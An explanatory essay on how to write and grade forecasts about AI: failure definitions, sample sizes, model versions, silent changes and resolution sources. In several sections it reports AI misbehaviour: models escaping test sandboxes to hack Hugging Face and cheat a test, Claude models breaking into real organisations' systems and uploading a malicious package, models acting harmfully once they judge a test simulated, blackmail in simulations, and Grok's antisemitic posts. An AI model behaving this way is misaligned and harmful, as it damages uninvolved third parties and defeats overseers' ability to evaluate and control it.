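With 300 attempts the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact solution is 0.99%). Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

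The rule of three is a quick check on any claim that a problem has gone away. Thirty attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 attempts without a failure, which few graders can run. The attempts must also be independent and resemble the use the forecast covers, so ten attempts at each of 30 requests don't count as 300 independent attempts.

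### Why successes and failures are unequal evidence

One success can show that a model has a capability, provided the grader rules out a lucky guess, an answer that was in the training data, and a human who did the hard part. Other people's failed attempts don't change this, however many there are.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a success is that it has one. The prompt may have been poor, or the model may have lacked a tool or enough time. The setup for the Remote Labor Index, for instance, became much more generous between its first results and those of July 2026. One success can disprove a forecast that models will fail "despite the best available prompting and tools", but nobody can test every setup to confirm it. The practical solution is to state how much effort the test requires. A forecaster could specify a skilled team with two weeks and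 $10,000 (invented figures), and accept that a success after the deadline with more effort doesn't change the grade.

The same logic works against developers when the question is whether a model will misbehave. One bad answer shows that the model can misbehave, but a test that finds no bad answers may only show that the testers didn't try the right request.

Another problem with published failures is that developers read about them too. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original blackmail evaluations, in which models resorted to blackmail in simulated situations. But its researchers then wrote new simulations, found other concerning behaviour, and published rough estimates of how often it occurred. A prediction that models would keep failing on the original examples could have been wrong even though a prediction about the wider class of errors was right, as with the questions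 that Marcus and Davis published for GPT-3.

Models can also recognise tests. When Anthropic recreated a 2026 security incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. This makes it hard to know what they would do in a real one.

### Grok and "MechaHitler"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. For late 2025, it predicted that in real deployment settings there would be "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its examples were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the erratic behaviour of "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. According to a footnote, these incidents were interesting because users didn't seem to have encouraged them, and people would still be able to get AIs "to say all sorts of things if you try".

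On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". A grader has to decide whether this refutes the prediction.

Users encouraged some of Grok's antisemitic posts. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". But in another thread, Grok attacked a woman it claimed to have identified from a screenshot, then made an antisemitic remark about her surname. Users asked what the remark meant only after Grok had made it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also describes some of the Nazi references as unprompted.

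xAI blamed an update that was live for 16 hours and contained old instructions, including one to match the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering. That explains how a hateful thread could produce a hateful reply without anybody asking for one. Not everyone accepted the explanation. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the claim that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified".

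AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists the incident as a potential counterexample. It accepts that the incident was as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but leaves open how much the incident should count, because user prompting and autonomous behaviour both played a part.

The footnote excludes things that users encouraged a chatbot to say, so the goaded posts don't count. It doesn't exclude bad instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and a company's instructions are part of any real deployment. If even one of the extreme posts was unprompted, as the reporting suggests, the prediction failed by the footnote's criteria. A strict reader could still say that the incident came too soon to count, because it happened in early July and the prediction appears under "Late 2025". That is the best remaining defence, but AI Futures Project didn't use it.

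This is one of the cases where "at least one failure" is a reasonable standard, because the forecast was that extreme incidents would stop. The forecast also needed a rule for mixed cases. One option is to check whether any user had requested or led up to the first offending message in a thread.

### Break-ins during tests

The 2026 security incidents raise a different question, which is whether a failure during a test counts as a failure in deployment.

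On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test of hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) identifies one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's latest public model. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

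Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later found a fourth case. OpenAI reported a similar mix-up with its own models at the same evaluator.

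These incidents would probably not have refuted the prediction in *AI 2027* even if it had been about 2026. "Real deployment settings" most naturally means use by customers, with the safeguards that customers get. In these incidents, the companies had switched off or weakened safeguards, and the models had been told to hack something. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

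There are decent arguments on the other side. GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available, and the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online, so a faulty connection was not always to blame.

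These arguments are enough to show that a differently worded forecast, "In 2026, no AI model will break into a company's systems without permission," is false, whatever one thinks about deployment. Forecasters who care about harm should use wording like that. Those who care about released products should specify that the model must be in its released form with its normal safeguards on.

It is also safer to define a failure by what the model did than by why it did it. In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. A forecast that "a misaligned AI will cause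 a security breach in 2026" could therefore have received opposite grades in August and September, even though what had happened to the victims was the same.

The incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on the tasks. In July Anthropic counted six bad runs among 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In an Anthropic test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The first rate covers several models and many harmless runs, the other two come from a test designed to provoke the failure, and none of them is the rate for ordinary customers.

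### A failure definition for the court-case example

The rewritten prediction asked for at least 200 completed briefs from each chatbot. That is too few for a threshold of 1%, because two bad briefs would be enough to reach it. A chatbot whose true rate is only 0.5% would have about a one in four chance of producing at least two in 200. With 1,000 briefs and a threshold of ten, its chance of landing on the wrong side falls to about 3%. (If the true rate is almost exactly 1%, the result will be close to a coin toss at any affordable sample size.)

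A usable definition could read as follows, with all numbers invented:

A brief fails if it cites at least one court case that does not exist, even if it includes a warning. A wrong date, wrong page number or false quotation is not a failure if the case is real. Graders send each chatbot different requests of the kind practising lawyers make, until it has completed 1,000 briefs. It gets one attempt at each, with its default settings and the search tools ordinary subscribers have. No request may ask for an invented case or contain one. The chatbot reaches the 1% threshold if at least ten briefs fail.

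The ban on requests that contain an invented case applies the lesson of the *AI 2027* footnote. It also excludes some realistic requests, because lawyers do paste in their opponents' briefs, and a good assistant ought to notice a fake case there. A forecaster who cares about that should test it separately.

A forecaster who specifies "default settings" is predicting a rate in ordinary use, which is the second reading. A forecaster who believes the stronger claim, that chatbots will invent cases no matter what anyone does, could instead invite challengers to submit their best setups and run the same test on each. That prediction would fail if any setup produced fewer than ten bad briefs in 1,000.

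The requests should be new, so that developers can't have already fixed the chatbot's failures on them. They should also look like real work, because a chatbot that detects a citation test might check its cases more carefully than it would for a lawyer's ordinary request.

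## Fixing which model the prediction is about

The court-case example now defines a bad brief, but the prediction still refers only to "three named chatbots". A name identifies a language model only loosely, because providers change what a name refers to, retire models before a forecast's deadline, and sometimes sell the same model under two names.

### What can change behind a name

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Replacing them is the most obvious way to change a model, but users' answers can also change for other reasons:

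- The provider can rewrite its standing instructions. xAI blamed a bad update for "MechaHitler", and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count two more faulty changes to Grok's instructions in 2025, both of which xAI blamed on rogue employees.
- A router can send requests to a different model or a faulty server. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and nobody detected them for weeks.
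- Storing the weights with less numerical precision makes a model cheaper to run and can slightly change its answers.
- A new tool can fix a failure without any change to the model. A chatbot that gains access to a legal database can look up its own citations.
- Safety filters can block or redirect requests that the model would have answered.
- Serving software and hardware affect the arithmetic. The same request can produce slightly different probabilities depending on which chips handle it and which other requests they are handling at the time.

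In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three causes, all in the tool rather than the model's weights. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. It restored the old setting on 7 April, according to The Decoder, after users said the tool felt less intelligent. A caching bug affected the tool from 26 March to 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, which combined with other changes to make the tool worse at coding. It removed the instruction four days later.

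None of this affected developers who used the same models through the programming interface (API), and Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. In late March, one person grading a forecast about "Claude Opus 4.6" could have tested the model through the API and found nothing unusual, while another could have tested it in Claude Code and measured a higher failure rate. If the forecast gave only the model's name, the graders couldn't tell from it which result was right.

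### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name whose underlying version the provider can change. Most forecasters write the name they see in the news, such as "GPT-4o", instead of a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later retirement list include three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. Anthropic sold two snapshots under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

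A short model name may be an alias or a fixed snapshot, depending on the provider and the model generation. In October 2025 Anthropic told developers that its aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A grader who used the same alias in two months could have tested two different models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, this changed with the 4.6 generation. The undated name "claude-opus-4-6" refers to one fixed snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. Anthropic promises to keep the model's weights and configuration fixed under each name, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

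OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* recommends snapshots to developers who want consistent behaviour, but the only one it lists is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. If OpenAI later adds a dated version, a forecaster who recorded the undated name may have to work out which version it referred to at the time.

A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the name will always refer to the same model either. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer reported requesting the 25 March preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and getting answers from the 6 May version. Google later redirected requests for the 6 May version too, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* Companies usually promise less about previews than about finished products, but many developers had reasonably assumed that a dated name meant a fixed model, and a grader could easily make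 the same mistake.

Providers can retire even a snapshot that never changes. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after its snapshot date.

Forecasts that run to the end of 2027 may outlast the models they are about. Anthropic guarantees Claude Fable 5.2 only until 9 November 2027. On Amazon's cloud service, the guarantee for GPT-6 Astra ends on 8 September, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. Both models may last longer, but a forecaster can't count on it. New users may also lose access before existing ones. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer described being refused a model that Google's documentation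 still listed as available. An independent grader who opens a new account for the test could have the same problem.

A forecast can also lose its baseline when a model is retired. Ren and Khoja's question about hallucinations in 2028 compares new models with GPT-4, but OpenAI scheduled the last snapshot of the original GPT-4 to shut down on 23 October 2026. A grader in 2028 will probably have to use old measurements of GPT-4 or rely on OpenAI to make new ones.

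A forecaster can avoid the problem of a model being retired by choosing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and keeping a copy. This works well for research but not for a prediction about the chatbots that lawyers use.

### Detecting silent changes

In 2023 users were complaining that GPT-4 was getting "dumber". Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released several months apart. Performance improved on some tasks and got worse on others, according to the summary in *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025). Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions that OpenAI openly treated as different, so their results weren't evidence of secret changes.

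Critics objected that the study had measured altered behaviour rather than lost capability. For example, if a model starts putting formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the answer exactly as written will fail it, even if the code is as good as before. Altered behaviour is enough to settle a forecast about what users get from ordinary requests, but for a forecast about what the model can do, the grader should also check whether a different prompt brings the old result back.

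Rerunning a large test often enough to catch silent changes is expensive. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The method Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025 is far cheaper because it needs only one output token per request.

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and −0.69 means about 50%. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeat the request N times on each of two occasions and average the results for each token. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value in that reply.

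Call the averages for k tokens a₁ to aₖ on the first occasion and b₁ to bₖ on the second. The test statistic is the average distance between them:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

To test whether S is larger than chance would explain, the researchers pool all 2N replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of N and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original S.

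Suppose two tokens average −0.5 and −1.5 in June, then −0.7 and −1.3 in July. Both averages moved by 0.2, so S is 0.2. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S that large, the p-value is 0.003, which is good evidence that something has changed.

The researchers first tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the method may not be more accurate. But hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the method and $332 with the algebra test, at API prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

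They then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months, using a stricter rule in place of the p-value. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 samples with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule excludes small changes.

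They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, of which 34 affected open-weight models. Although anyone can download an open-weight model and check what it is, a company that hosts one can change how it runs the model or swap in another version.

Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains only part of that total. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly sell closed models, had three changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, none of them on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 changes in about 32 endpoint-years, roughly four times the rate.

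No provider confirmed a change. The researchers wrote to some of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

The method has serious limits for grading forecasts. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The method could also miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer.

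A detected change may not affect the behaviour being forecast. The method can detect a single step of extra training, which would be very unlikely to affect how often a chatbot invents court cases. And even if the method detects no change in an API, the chat application built on the same model may still have new instructions or tools.

Other methods use only the text of the answers. Dima and colleagues compared features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary across large samples, including 2,000 fictional reviews from each of five OpenAI models. They could tell models apart, but that is easier than detecting a small update to one model.

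B3IT, a 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues, uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can alter which token it produces. To find such prompts, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, as low as possible, send each prompt three times, and keep those that get different replies. They later send the same prompts again and check whether the mix of replies has changed. In tests on altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the best competing text-only method scored 0.88 at $67. Reading the log probabilities is still cheaper where a provider reports them.

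Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A grader who kept using the old name would have tested the wrong model and might not have noticed.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found suitable prompts on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. It also can't run in its standard form on recent Claude models, which no longer let users adjust the temperature. All of these methods are most useful to a grader as alarms. If one signals a change during a test, the grader can repeat some of the actual tasks to see whether the failure rate has moved.

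### The two versions of o3

OpenAI, for example, used the name o3 for two different reasoning models. When it announced the first in December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize published the model's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released the second model in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for it.

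| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | "Low" compute | 76% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | "High" compute | 88% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No valid score |

("Low" and "high" don't mean the same thing for the preview as for the released model.)

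OpenAI confirmed that the preview and the released version were different models. The preview handled only text, while the released model also handled images. The preview also had more computing available for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't trained the released model directly on the puzzles. It had also tuned the released model for chat and other products. Any of these differences could explain part of the drop, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

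Suppose someone had predicted in November 2024 that "o3 will score at least 70% on ARC-AGI-1 by May 2025" (an invented forecast). An optimist could accurately quote ARC Prize's score for the preview to show that the forecast was right, and a sceptic could just as accurately quote its score for the released model to show that it was wrong. The same ambiguity affects the argument about whether 2024 brought a "massive advance". Habryka counted o3's evaluations as evidence that it did, but people who tried o3 in 2025 weren't using the model that had earned those scores.

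At high reasoning effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the tasks the model answered first tended to be easier. A forecaster who specifies a high setting should also say how to grade the forecast if the model doesn't finish.

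Something similar happened on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, but the research organisation Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that the set of problems had also changed, so the model wasn't the only difference. Dataconomy (2025) adds that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" and that OpenAI's original results included a lower figure close to Epoch's. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version more for real-world use and speed.

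The gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI misreported anything. But anyone who bases a forecast on a preview's scores should say whether the preview counts.

### One model under two names

Different names can also refer to nearly the same model. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as having the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5 but without its safety classifiers, which check for dangerous requests. A forecast about mathematical ability should get the same grade for both, but a forecast about refusing dangerous requests might not, because only Fable 5 has the classifiers.

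The underlying model matters whenever a forecast counts models. The court-case example requires at least two of three chatbots to reach the 1% threshold. If two of them run on the same underlying model, one weakness in that model could make the prediction come true. The forecaster should choose chatbots from three different developers.

A new model name doesn't prove a new capability, which was the problem with using "GPT-5" as a measure of progress in Marcus's 2024 list. Forecasts about progress should specify both the model's name and a result it must achieve.

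### Three readings of a named model

A forecast that names a model can refer to the snapshot available when the forecaster wrote it, to whichever model has that name at the deadline, or to any public model. Suppose the court-case prediction dates from December 2026. As before, it comes true only if each of two chatbots produces at least ten bad briefs in 1,000. All the results below are invented.

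| Reading | Bad briefs per 1,000 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The three snapshots of December 2026 | 31, 14 and 6 | True |
| Whatever has the three names in December 2027 | 12, 5 and 2 | False |
| Any public models | At least 10 for several old or cheap chatbots | True |

The first reading makes the outcome independent of AI progress. Anyone could run the test in December 2026, and waiting a year would only add the risk that a provider retires a snapshot. This reading suits a bet about a measurement nobody has made yet, such as how often a newly released model invents cases, but not a claim about what chatbots will do in the future.

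The second reading follows a product as it improves, which is closer to what most people mean by "still". Its weakness is that the provider controls the product's name, and could move it to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes or drop it.

On the third reading, the prediction is about every model in the field. This works well for capability claims because one model's success is enough to make the claim true. AI Futures Project used this reading to grade a forecast from *AI 2027* that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. The best score by any model was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the forecast was too high. The comparison was generous to the forecast because that model's snapshot is dated August.

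A failure claim about "any public model" is very easy to meet, because somebody will always offer an old or badly made chatbot. The fair counterpart to AI Futures Project's method is to ask whether even the best public model fails. In the example, the chatbot with two bad briefs per 1,000 would make that stronger claim false.

The original court-case prediction was about "leading chatbots" at the end of 2027, so the second reading fits it best. The forecaster can reduce the problem with names by choosing services instead of models. Anthropic's status table lists 25 current and recently retired models, all called Claude, so "the default model in Claude" will probably still mean something in December 2027 even if Fable 5.2 is gone. The forecaster could choose ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which also come from three different developers.

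### What to record

A grader who saves the right details during the test can answer most later objections about the model. For the court-case example, the record should include:

- The exact identifier in each request and the one in each response. In the Gemini case they differed. Chat applications often show only a short name, so the grader should save that along with the subscription plan and the app's version.
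- The date and time of every attempt. If a provider later admits to a bug, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, other people can see which briefs it might have affected.
- The settings, including reasoning effort, search tools and any limits on time or length. GPT-6 Astra alone offers five levels of reasoning effort.
- All the instructions the grader wrote. The provider's own instructions are usually hidden, which is another reason to record the date.
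- The raw outputs, including refusals and unfinished briefs. A list of pass marks can't show whether a grader mistook an obscure real case for an invented one, and nobody can regenerate the briefs after the model retires.

It also helps to test all three chatbots in the same few days. If testing takes two months, an update halfway through could leave a single failure rate that describes neither version.

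The last rule to write before the forecast opens covers what happens if the provider retires a model. If the rule is to use the provider's recommended replacement, it has to specify which day's recommendation counts, because recommendations change. In summer 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to developers who were losing o3. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, although the shutdown date was still 11 December.

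For a forecast about a particular snapshot, the safest rule is to run the test well before the guaranteed period ends and keep that result. The court-case example follows services, so it needs a different rule. The forecaster could add this paragraph, in which the dates and conditions are invented:

> The three chatbots are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each one, graders test the default model that subscribers on the cheapest paid plan receive between 27 and 31 December 2027, whatever its name. If a service has changed its name, its successor from the same company counts. If one service has closed, both of the others must reach the threshold. If more than one has closed, the judge annuls the question.

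## Choosing the source that settles the question

A forecaster who has named the models and defined a failure must also choose a resolution source, months or years before anyone uses it to look up the result. The source can change in that time. In 2025, a company dropped a category that a question depended on, and a benchmark's maintainers replaced most of its tasks.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

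The survey that AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran for 2025 is a useful case because the organisers wrote fairly careful questions and later published every outcome. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, answering as many questions as they liked (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the group as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

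Five questions each asked for the best score on a different benchmark by the end of 2025. Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, have come up already. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

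Four more questions were about the risk levels OpenAI gives its own models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The last two were about AI companies' revenue and a Gallup poll on the country's most important problem. For the risk questions, the median forecast in the table is a probability.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
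| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk reaches medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk reaches high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk reaches high | Medium | 40% | Not graded |
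| Model autonomy risk reaches medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Revenue ended the year at nearly twice the median forecast. Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

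### Sources that changed during the year

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the new version doesn't track persuasion. The organisers left the persuasion question ungraded because nobody could say whether the level would have reached high. They could grade the cybersecurity and autonomy questions only because OpenAI had reported medium levels for both before the change.

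The CBRN question was harder to settle. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that it would resolve as ambiguous, because the new framework covers biological and chemical risks but defines them differently. It was eventually graded Yes because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition by giving people with only basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat. That decision is reasonable, but the question had asked what level OpenAI would report under a category that no longer existed. Most respondents thought a rise unlikely, so changing the grade from ambiguous to Yes made their records look worse. A sentence written in 2024 about renamed or merged categories would have prevented the problem.

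The RE-Bench question specified "the original 7" tasks, but the winning score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five. The model averaged 1.13 on those five. Its seven-task average would be 1.1 if it averaged about 1.0 on the missing two, but 0.81 if it made no progress on them, in which case the median forecast would look much too high. The tasks also have different maximum scores, so the highest possible five-task average ranges from about 1.5 to 2.0 depending on which two are missing, compared with 1.8 for all seven.

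Epoch AI first published the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a much smaller crowd of ten forecasters predicted 70.8% on the same question, so the correction cut their error from 4.5 points to 1.8. The survey materials gave human performance as 72.4%, so the correction would also have changed a hypothetical forecast that "AI will match people on OSWorld in 2025" from false to true.

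Even the corrected score is hard to compare with earlier ones. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and have since updated a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. The organisers had avoided this problem with Cybench by tying the question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper.

In the FrontierMath question, respondents saw a score of 24% for o3 from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the 40.7% that settled the question came from Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 is about 18.7%, so the gain on its scale was about 22 points. A forecaster who expected a gain of 16 points and added it to OpenAI's figure would still have predicted 40%, which is almost exactly right.

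The revenue baseline was out of date before the survey opened because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The survey gave $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the new one. The outdated baseline therefore explains about a third of that respondent's error, and the rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold. The question also asked for "publicly reported" revenue, but xAI bought the social network X during the year, so the organisers planned to estimate how much of the combined company's revenue came from AI.

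A smaller problem with using Gallup's monthly poll was that the question didn't specify whether to use one month's figure or an average of several. Any choice would have given a figure far below the forecast of 2%, so the omission didn't affect the grade this time.

### The best score anyone has published

The answer to a "best score by" question is the highest score that somebody has measured and published and that the grader has found, which can be quite different from what AI can do.

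The best published score is usually lower than the best score models could get, because some models haven't been tested. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have beaten Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, but nobody had published scores for them. Graders can also miss published results. The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

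Companies also decide what to publish. Several respondents expected them to hold back high Cybench scores, which might attract scrutiny by suggesting that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks. That worry was sensible, but it contributed to forecasts that were too low. Companies have the opposite incentive with SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. Differences in reported progress on the two benchmarks therefore partly reflect how willing companies are to publish the scores.

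Luck, by contrast, inflates the top score. Suppose five equally good models each take a benchmark once, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of about one point. The best score will on average be about 1.2 points above the models' true level. With fifty such models, it will be about 2.2 points above. A popular benchmark can therefore show a little progress just because more people are running it.

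The rules about attempts matter more. For RE-Bench the organisers accepted a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 attempts at each task and kept the best, because the tasks come with an automatic score that the model can use. For SWE-bench Verified they accepted only a single attempt, since programmers rarely have the hidden tests that would tell them which of five solutions works. That excluded o3's reported 71.7%, which was the best of five. Epoch AI's table still gives 71.7% as the level after o3's announcement, and some respondents extrapolated from it even though it wouldn't have counted.

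Forecasters who care about the leaderboard can ask for the highest score that a named organisation has published by a given date, accepting that some models may be missing. If they care about capability instead, they can count scores published up to three months after the deadline for models that were public before it. The extra time reduces the bias from slow testing but doesn't help if nobody tests the best model.

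### Betting on the "best AI model"

Prediction markets on which company has the best AI model mostly avoid these problems by relying on a single public ranking, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Visitors to Arena's website compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Arena scores each model from these votes, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Traders are therefore betting on the preferences of Arena's voters, and a model that Arena doesn't list can't win.

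The ranking has a setting called style control. Voters tend to prefer longer answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when the content is no better. Arena's statistical model can separate that preference from the rest of a model's appeal:

ln(odds that A beats B) = a − b + c × s

Here a and b are the two models' scores, s is the difference in length and formatting between their answers, and c is the effect of style on votes. Arena estimates c from all its data. Turning style control off removes the last term, so a model gets full credit for votes it won because of its formatting.

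Suppose model A wins 55% of its votes against model B (an invented figure). The natural logarithm of the odds is 0.20, so A leads by 0.20 with style control off. If style accounts for 0.30 in A's favour, B leads by 0.10 with style control on. Both rankings come from the same votes, so a market's rules have to specify which one counts.

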